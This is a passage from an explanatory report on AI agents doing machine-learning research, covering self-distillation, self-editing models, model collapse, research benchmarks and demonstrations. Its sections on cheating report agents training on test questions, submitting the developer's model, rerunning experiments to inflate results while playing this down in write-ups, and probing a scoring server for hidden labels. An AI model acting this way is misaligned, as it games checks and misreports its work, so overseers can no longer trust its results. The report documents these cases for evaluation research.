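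Hübotter and colleagues wanted to replace GRPO's single pass-or-fail score with a correction for every word. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model first answers a question $x$ as a student. A computer runs the answer and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the feedback includes that solution too. The same model then acts as the teacher. It reads the question and the feedback and goes back over the student's answer, calculating how likely it would now find each possible next word. It does not write a new answer. Training minimises

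$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before word $t$. The first term inside the brackets is the student and the second is the teacher. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

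An example from the paper shows where the correction falls. A user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model answers with `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` already stops just before its second number, so the fault lies in the `+ 1`. Suppose that after writing `range(1, n` the student gives a probability of 0.9 to the plus sign and 0.1 to the closing bracket. The teacher, having read the feedback, gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at this point is

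$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

At most other points, such as the function's name, the student and teacher agree and the loss is close to zero, so training changes little besides the mistake. If one step moves the student's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the loss at the bracket falls to about 0.58. After enough steps, the model closes the bracket without the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), which uses a related method, describes this as distillation that "compiles away" the need for feedback.

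On 131 competition programming questions, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model had trained on these same questions, with half of the tests available to it, so the scores measure how well it learned from feedback, not how well it would do on new questions. On science and tool-use questions that Hübotter and colleagues had held back from training, SDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, 70.2% to 66.6%.

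A harder trial bears more directly on how a model can learn what it does not know. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming questions that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts and let it train on the error messages from one question at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for an unchanged model given the same number of attempts. On most of the hard questions in these trials, the teacher could not solve the problem either, even with feedback on a first attempt. It could still identify parts of a failed answer that looked wrong, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution.

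Feedback does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, and got 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The proposed explanation is that the checker already scored speed in fine detail, so a teacher interpreting the results had little to add. Results with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% over three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was the same each time.

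Correcting one word at a time also has a weakness in theory, because an early choice affects which choices come later. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) constructs a two-step problem in which word-by-word correction gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while training that accounts for the whole sequence reaches 2/5. This proves that SDPO's word-by-word correction can settle on a worse policy, but not that it often does so in practice.

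### A model that edits its own weights

In the experiments so far, an ordinary training program calculated every change to the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) switched that program off and let the model choose the changes, which they call self-rewriting. In each session, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could inspect its weights, write code to alter them and run up to 20 checks, including comparisons of the edited model with the original. It could then submit or withdraw its edit.

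In the best edit, the model raised just one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model's explanation, this makes those layers discard earlier text sooner. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points with a margin of error of about 1.6. The share of answers that ran out of space before finishing fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Since that drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, the edit probably helped the model to finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics. With a higher length limit, the unedited model might have finished some of the same answers.

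Fan and colleagues started each of their eight consecutive sessions from the original weights, so the gains were not cumulative, although their statement that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions makes them sound so. The model withdrew in five sessions. Its three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, with the last coming from the eighth session. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so the rising order was luck, and three different results would fall in that order one time in six.

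Smaller models in the same family failed. The table shows their scores on new problems for editing their own weights and for trying to repair a copy that Fan and colleagues had deliberately damaged.

| Model size (weights) | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits after they had cut its score to 0% in its own tests | 0% before and after |
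| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% before and after |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The smallest model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The two mid-sized models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That may be right, but each smaller model had only one complete session of each kind. The largest model also withdrew its edit under the same conditions as the smaller models, and it succeeded only in sessions with shorter, faster tests.

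The repair is a small example of a model doing maintenance. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of a 27-billion-weight model with very strong noise, then asked the undamaged model to find and fix the fault without seeing the original values. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in one matrix and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The repaired copy scored 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The fault was easy to spot, and restoring a backup of the weights would have undone all the damage.

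In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), each round did build on the last. Another Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, wrote up to eight edits to itself per round. A program tested the edits on 500 problems that the model never saw and kept the best one if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next round of edits. The gains over five rounds were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points.

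Even the small gains may be partly luck, because the best of eight useless edits would often look slightly helpful on any one set of problems. A fairer test uses a separate set of 500 problems that played no part in choosing edits. Accuracy on these rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. This gain is encouraging but far from a runaway process, and Zhang and Li give no margin of error for it.

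### Model collapse

These methods all train a model on only some of what it writes. Training on all of it can make successive models worse, a decline that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

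Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If one model's output happens to leave out a rare disease, the next model trained on that output won't learn about it, and later rounds won't bring it back. Common subjects almost never vanish this way. Unusual material therefore keeps disappearing by chance, and each model's output is narrower than the last. Each model also passes on its errors in fitting the data, and these add up.

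One reply is to keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor damage when each generation also trained on 10% of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and added each round's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. They analysed a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If $E_1$ is the error after the first round, the error after $n$ rounds is

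$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n\,E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{add}} \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\Big) E_1 < 1.65\,E_1$$

Replacing the data makes the error grow without limit, while adding to it keeps the error below 1.65 times its initial value. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern. The drawback of adding data is that the dataset keeps growing and the original human data must still be available.

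The other reply is to filter the output with a checker, as Absolute Zero does. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse if it selects well enough. A checker adds outside information in each round, so errors do not simply pass from one model to the next. But it protects only what it checks. For example, a checker that accepts any correct program does nothing to preserve unusual ways of writing programs.

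The newest experiments support both the worry and the replies. Zhang and Li cite *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) as a warning that repeated self-training can drift, so they use an outside test to choose which edits to keep. Their model had not declined after five rounds. Hübotter and colleagues found some narrowing even with a checker. When they fine-tuned their model on successful programs it had written with the help of feedback, its coding score rose from 27.9% to 42.7%, but its score on a creative-writing test fell from 13.7 to 8.9. With SDPO, the creative-writing score fell only to 11.1. This may be because SDPO's teacher comments on the student's own attempts instead of supplying finished answers to copy.

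### Where the gains level off

Weaker models gain less from teaching themselves. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a model with 3 billion weights by 5.7 points, compared with 10.2 points at 7 billion and 13.2 points at 14 billion. The smallest model stopped improving on the kinds of problem it trained on, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, probably because a model that small uses feedback poorly. All these models had already been pretrained, so the "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the training that came afterward.

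In SDPO, a better student also makes a better teacher, so Hübotter and colleagues varied how the teacher is updated to see whether the gains compound. With a teacher frozen at the start of training, the student's best score was 48.8%. Letting the teacher improve slowly along with the student raised this to between 49.3% and 50.6%. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, the best score was only 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the feedback, and very little from having a better teacher.

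People also supply the checker, or the material that makes checking possible. Absolute Zero relies on Python, SEAL on questions and answers written by people, and the weight-editing experiments on mathematics problems with known solutions. A review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), considers SDPO best suited to fields such as code and tool use, where a computer can test the result. A related method, OPSD, needs worked solutions instead. Hübotter and colleagues do not settle whether SDPO would help with open-ended writing, and they warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback.

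People also chose the field and decided what counted as improvement, though the models had some freedom in how to improve. Fan and colleagues told their model to become better at competition mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues decided which three kinds of problem their model would set. Skills can spread beyond the chosen field, as they did from code to mathematics in Absolute Zero, but the fall in creative-writing scores shows that progress in one field can make a model worse in another.

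## Standard tests of AI agents on machine-learning research

In most of the self-teaching experiments, people designed the training procedure and the model supplied only the examples or the edits. A system that took over research would have to design the procedure too. Standard tests, or benchmarks, measure how well agents do this. Every agent gets the same task under the same conditions, so researchers can compare models with each other and, where human results exist, with people.

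### How the tests are built

Most of these tests begin with a program that works but could work better. The agent also gets a computer, a fixed budget of time or computing power, and a way to score its progress. It edits the program, runs it, reads the score and tries again until the budget runs out. To compare tasks that use different units, designers often place each result on a scale between the starting program and an expert's solution:

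$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

If the starting program scores 40, the expert's solution 60 and the agent's 55, the result is 0.75. An agent that beats the expert scores above 1.

The tests differ most in their human baseline, which may be a day's work by one expert, a product that a professional team released, or a published discovery.

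The narrowest tests require no invention. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. According to Clark, the best agent scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024. By December 2025, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared the test solved. MLE-Bench, which is slightly more open-ended, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

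### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Clark gives the average speedups: 2.9 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 that November, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

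Once a program is fast, small savings in time raise the speedup multiple sharply. If the original took 100 seconds, a 4-fold speedup cuts it to 25 seconds, a 30-fold speedup to 3.3 and a 52-fold speedup to 1.9. The last two months of progress, from 30-fold to 52-fold, would have saved only 1.4 of the original 100 seconds. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. It gives more weight to comparing models with each other, and with a person, on the same task.

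That comparison is also incomplete, because the human figure is the time a researcher needs to reach a fourfold improvement, not the most a researcher could achieve. Someone with two weeks would presumably get much further. Anthropic calls Claude's performance at this kind of work "superhuman", which seems fair for a day's work on a small program with a reliable score.

### Short and long budgets

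An earlier test shows why the time budget matters. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as fine-tuning a small model or speeding up a kernel, the low-level code that runs an operation on a graphics chip (GPU). People and agents worked under the same conditions, with one to six Nvidia H100 GPUs. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting program in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the designers' own solution in 24%.

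With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

These budgets could cover several separate attempts, of which only the best counted. That suited the agents, which submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people. Most of their attempts achieved almost nothing, but a few were very good. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in half an hour, sixteen tries in eight hours give it a chance of

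$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

However, even 64 tries only help if the agent can come up with the right approach. The experts' 32 hours were also split across several attempts, so their lead does not show what one person could do in 32 hours. Their lead may come as much from different experts having different ideas as from any one expert's persistence.

The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, yet both models produced kernels that ran faster than those of all nine experts who tried that task. The point at which people overtake agents is probably much later now. METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, also measures the length of task an agent can complete about half the time, where length is the time a person would need. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours on this measure, near the limit of what METR could measure.

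### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets agents the broader task of teaching a model themselves. An agent receives a small base model that has had only its bulk training, and a test the model must do well on. With internet access and ten hours on one H100, the agent must find data, choose a training method, write the code from scratch and submit the trained model. Four base models and seven tests make 28 combinations. The human baseline is the version of each model that its developer post-trained and released.

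In one logged run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model from Google to program. The agent found a suitable dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test questions, and began training on 203,178 examples. The training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. It then found the missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and trained once more on 30,000 examples. The Gemma model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%, and the fees for using Opus 4.5 came to $4.62. The agent recovered competently, but an experienced engineer would have timed a few training steps before committing six hours to the first run.

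In the first published results, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%. The average gives each test $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{developer}} - s_i^{\text{untrained}}}$$

so tests on which the developers gained little count for more. A convenient result of this weighting is that $(23.2 - 7.5)/(51.1 - 7.5) \approx 0.36$ is the average share of the gap that the agent closed. Opus 4.6 thus produced a bit more than a third of the improvement that the professional teams had.

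Even that is generous, because much of the improvement came from correcting the format of the answers. Base models often fail these tests by answering in the wrong format. On graduate-level science questions with four choices, they scored 8.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Rank and colleagues therefore also tested base models with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' version |
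|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Tool use | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6's entire lead over the models with examples in the prompt comes from the test of tool use, which here means writing a correctly formed call to a piece of software. On the other six tests taken together, up to ten hours of training did slightly worse than a handful of examples.

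Agents did beat the developers in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained a Gemma model to score 89% on a test of tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to score 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official release. These results are striking because the agents used only ten GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), while developers spend thousands on post-training. But the developers were training a general assistant that also had to converse, reason and refuse dangerous requests, whereas the agent could let other abilities get worse to raise one score.

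The agents were not very inventive. All of them relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked answers, and only the Claude agents sometimes added a round of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Many also stopped early. Opus 4.5 gained nothing after about five hours, and Rank and colleagues abandoned 20-hour runs because agents often quit before the tenth hour.

Even so, scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, which would be 47% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions. The most recent scores, from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper on a new post-training agent, are higher still. On one of the small base models, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the untrained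 model and 44.8% for the developer's version. That is roughly four-fifths of the gap, though an average over all four models might differ.

GPT-5.6 Sol's student beat the official version on tool use, by 93.5% to 84.0%, and came within three points of it on health advice and graduate science. In creative writing it scored only 13.6%, against 49.2% for the official version. Claude Opus 4.8's student scored 37.2% in creative writing but averaged only 30.8% overall. Creative writing has no answer key, which may be why it is harder for agents to teach than tool use.

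Some of the progress comes from better harnesses. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's work, for example by keeping a tree of the datasets it has tried or by making it plan, train and evaluate in separate stages. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks in post-training, so that a model can learn the skill directly. If many developers train their models on such tasks, a high PostTrainBench score will be weaker evidence of how an agent would handle unfamiliar research.

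### Cheating in research tests

An agent that can run any code has many opportunities for reward hacking. PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, altering the scoring program or submitting a different model. A language model checks each run's code and data for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

In an audit of the later agents, this judge raised 23 flags against five agents for training on test material. Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 graduate science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming questions from the test into its training data, in one case changing only the function names. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's finished model and admitted it in a note in the script.

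Some violations look unintentional. The tool-use test questions are available online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice that they were the test. In another run, the same agent noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, but it did so more than four hours later, after several failures. Rank and colleagues suspect that by then the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

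These cases cast some doubt on the agents' successes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89% on tool use, the test where it most often trained on the answers. If it did so in that run, the judge should have caught it, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

Models of similar ability seem to differ a great deal in how often they cheat. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 points behind, and had no flags. These results are thin evidence for the suggestion that more capable agents cheat more. A developer who delegates research therefore has to check the particular agent's work.

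### Choosing the next step in an investigation

Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try next, and these decisions can't be scored automatically. Anthropic tested various Claude models on this kind of judgement, using records of its staff working with Claude between January and March 2026 on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. The models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

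Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The choice of moments strongly favours the models. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and each independently picks a sound next step 70% of the time. Among the moments when the researcher picked badly, the model still picks well 70% of the time, so it appears to win 70% of these contests despite being no better than the researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

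The two results together allow a rough estimate. Let $p$ be the share of decisions in which the researcher goes wrong, and assume that the 20% holds for Mythos Preview. The model would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p) > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.68$$

Researchers at a leading company surely don't make the wrong choice in two-thirds of their decisions, so in early 2026 they were still better judges than the models. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. A model that often has a better idea when a person is about to waste an afternoon can also be very useful, if the person recognises that the idea is better.

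### Rediscovering a published method

Owen and Bye (2026) describe the most open test, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI. An agent must invent a training method, implement it, analyse the results and keep improving the method until the agent succeeds or gives up. The human baseline is SDPO, the self-distillation method in which a model uses feedback to correct its own answers. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without internet access, and neither had been trained on the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times as many as in PostTrainBench, to beat a strong existing method by as much as SDPO does.

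Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the older method could have used the extra hours for more training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made outside the rules, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. In the original coding experiment, SDPO led GRPO by 7.6 points, and 15% of that lead would be about one point. Even Sol's smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that it had access to.

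Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Even identical runs differ by chance. If their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level, even when the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that these were unhelpful, already known, or both.

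Inflated claims make an automated researcher less useful even when some of its work is good, because a person has to check all of it. The cheating in PostTrainBench left traces that a program could look for, such as test questions in the training data. A misleading account of an honest-looking experiment is harder to catch, and Owen and Bye had to go through the submissions themselves.

While Epoch AI was finishing the study, the companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing these models could show only whether AI could implement the method, not whether it could invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not credit the method, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but dropped it after several discouraging experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch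 AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and that choice favours the human side because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded. Most research projects do not produce a method that good, and many good researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would fail to find one. Anthropic's comparison had the opposite bias, since all 129 moments it used were human mistakes. A fairer version of InnovationEval would give several human teams the same starting code and budget as the agents. Owen and Bye plan to expand the test, and report that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

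OpenRSI, an open research group with academic partners, has published a preview of larger tests, with tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 GPU-hours per run. Agents will start from the procedure that human developers used in a real project and try to improve on it.

### Why the narrow and open tests disagree

An agent can be more than ten times as good as a researcher on one test and achieve 15% of a researcher's gain on another partly because the researchers did very different work. In the first test, a researcher spent an afternoon speeding up a small program, while in the second, researchers produced a new method worth publishing. The 52-fold speedup would look less impressive if Anthropic compared Claude's code with the best that a team of specialists could write in months.

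The speed of feedback also matters. In the training-speed test, an agent can change a line, time the program and know almost at once whether the change helped, so it can make progress even if most of its attempts fail, as they did for the agents in RE-Bench. But a new training method may need hours of computing before it shows any benefit, and the benefit may be no larger than the chance variation between runs. An agent then has to decide which few experiments to run and whether a disappointing result means that the idea is bad, and trying many things quickly helps little with either decision.

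Known techniques also help more in the narrow tests. Standard methods exist for making code faster or teaching a model to format a software call, and most of them appear in models' training data. InnovationEval required something better than the existing methods, so reproducing them was not enough.

The models that knew SDPO already had the idea and still fell short, so AI agents lack more than ideas. Anthropic comes close to the opposite view when it says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But a paper leaves out many small choices, and a first attempt at a new method often fails because of a bug or a badly chosen setting. Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that works. Carrying out an experiment includes telling a bad idea from a bad implementation. The narrow tests rarely require this, because the agent can mostly rely on a fast and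 reliable score instead.

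## Demonstrations of AI agents improving AI systems

Standard tests count an agent's failures as well as its successes. Demonstrations are looser evidence because a team picks a problem, builds an agent for it and reports what the agent achieved. One real success shows that an AI system can do the job, but not how often it would succeed, since the team chose the problem and may have tried others first. Demonstrations can come closer to real work, though, and some of these agents changed software that a large company runs every day.

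Most of these demonstrations build on one simple loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a loop in which an agent repeatedly edits a single piece of code and keeps each edit that improves a validation score. Because such a loop never accepts an edit that lowers the score, it can get stuck on a version that no single edit improves, even if two edits together would. Larger systems reduce this risk by keeping several versions at once.

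### Evolving faster programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and shows it to a Gemini model, together with other versions and their scores. The model proposes an edit. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program, and stores it in the database with its score. A small, fast model proposes many edits, and a larger one occasionally proposes better ones.

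Scoring one candidate can take 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can first run tests that need less computing and drop the candidates that do badly. It usually needs only a few thousand candidates, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. The method works only where a program can do the scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude any task that needs experiments by hand.

Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models inside AlphaEvolve itself. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which chips do in smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices, which made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The second figure is so much smaller because the kernel is only one part of training. If it took a share $f$ of the training time and now runs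 at 1.23 times its old speed, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \quad \text{so} \quad f \approx 0.05$$

Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only about 5% of training time. On a 100-day training run, the actual saving is one day.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. By May 2025, Google had been using the rule for more than a year. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and engineers adopted the change after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, but it does not say what the computing for those experiments cost.

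On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time, according to the announcement. The announcement gives no comparable figures for engineering, so the kernel and the scheduling rule could be typical results or the best of many attempts.

A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its cache, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, but Klarna's gain is far larger than Google's earlier 1%, perhaps because Google's specialists had already tuned Gemini's software heavily.

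People do more of the work than AlphaEvolve's loop suggests. Google DeepMind set up most of the mathematics experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt at a scoring rule.

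*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers built an environment to score AlphaEvolve's designs, ran AlphaEvolve briefly and checked measures it was not optimising. If those measures lagged behind the score, the researchers found out why, fixed the environment and ran AlphaEvolve for longer.

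### Inventing a training method

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's agents a less mechanical problem from alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. Both were Qwen models, the weak one with 0.5 billion weights and the strong one with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task on which OpenAI's 2023 methods had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap.

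Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each on its own isolated computer. They proposed ideas, trained models, and shared findings on a forum and code in a common store. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which scored predictions whenever an agent submitted them. Wen and colleagues let the agents choose their own steps, because a prescribed workflow had made them perform worse in early trials. The agents tended to test an idea with little compute before committing to a full training run.

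Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents in two ways. First, two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Second, the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly selecting for submissions that got lucky on the test questions. Neither advantage seems large enough to explain the gap between 23% and 97%, so the agents found something that the tuned methods lacked.

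One of their methods, which recovered 78%, shows the kind of idea involved. It treats the weak teacher's label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong model's own untrained opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 60% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. Suppose also that, on questions like this one, the teacher picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. Bayes' rule then gives

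$$P(A \mid \text{teacher picks } B) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.7} \approx 0.46$$

The student trains on this 46% instead of treating "B" as certain. If the teacher were no better than a coin toss on such questions, the figure would stay at 60%. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from features such as its confidence, trains the student, then repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions.

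Wen and colleagues also tried this method on Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's predictions before training were too weak to correct the labels on that data, so the first term in the formula carried little information. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those predictions was too crude. On other small-scale data, the agents' best method worked for both mathematics and programming, while a second method worked only for mathematics.

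People chose the problem, built the datasets, designed the score and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents converged on a few familiar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role that people played, but this understates their work on the problem, datasets and score.

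The score was especially hard to design because the agents kept finding ways around it. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the programming data, agents ran the code instead. Some extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and after they blocked these tricks, the agents found new ones. The researchers therefore let the agents optimise only on the chatbot data, which were harder to exploit. They recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

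### A larger trial with human competitors

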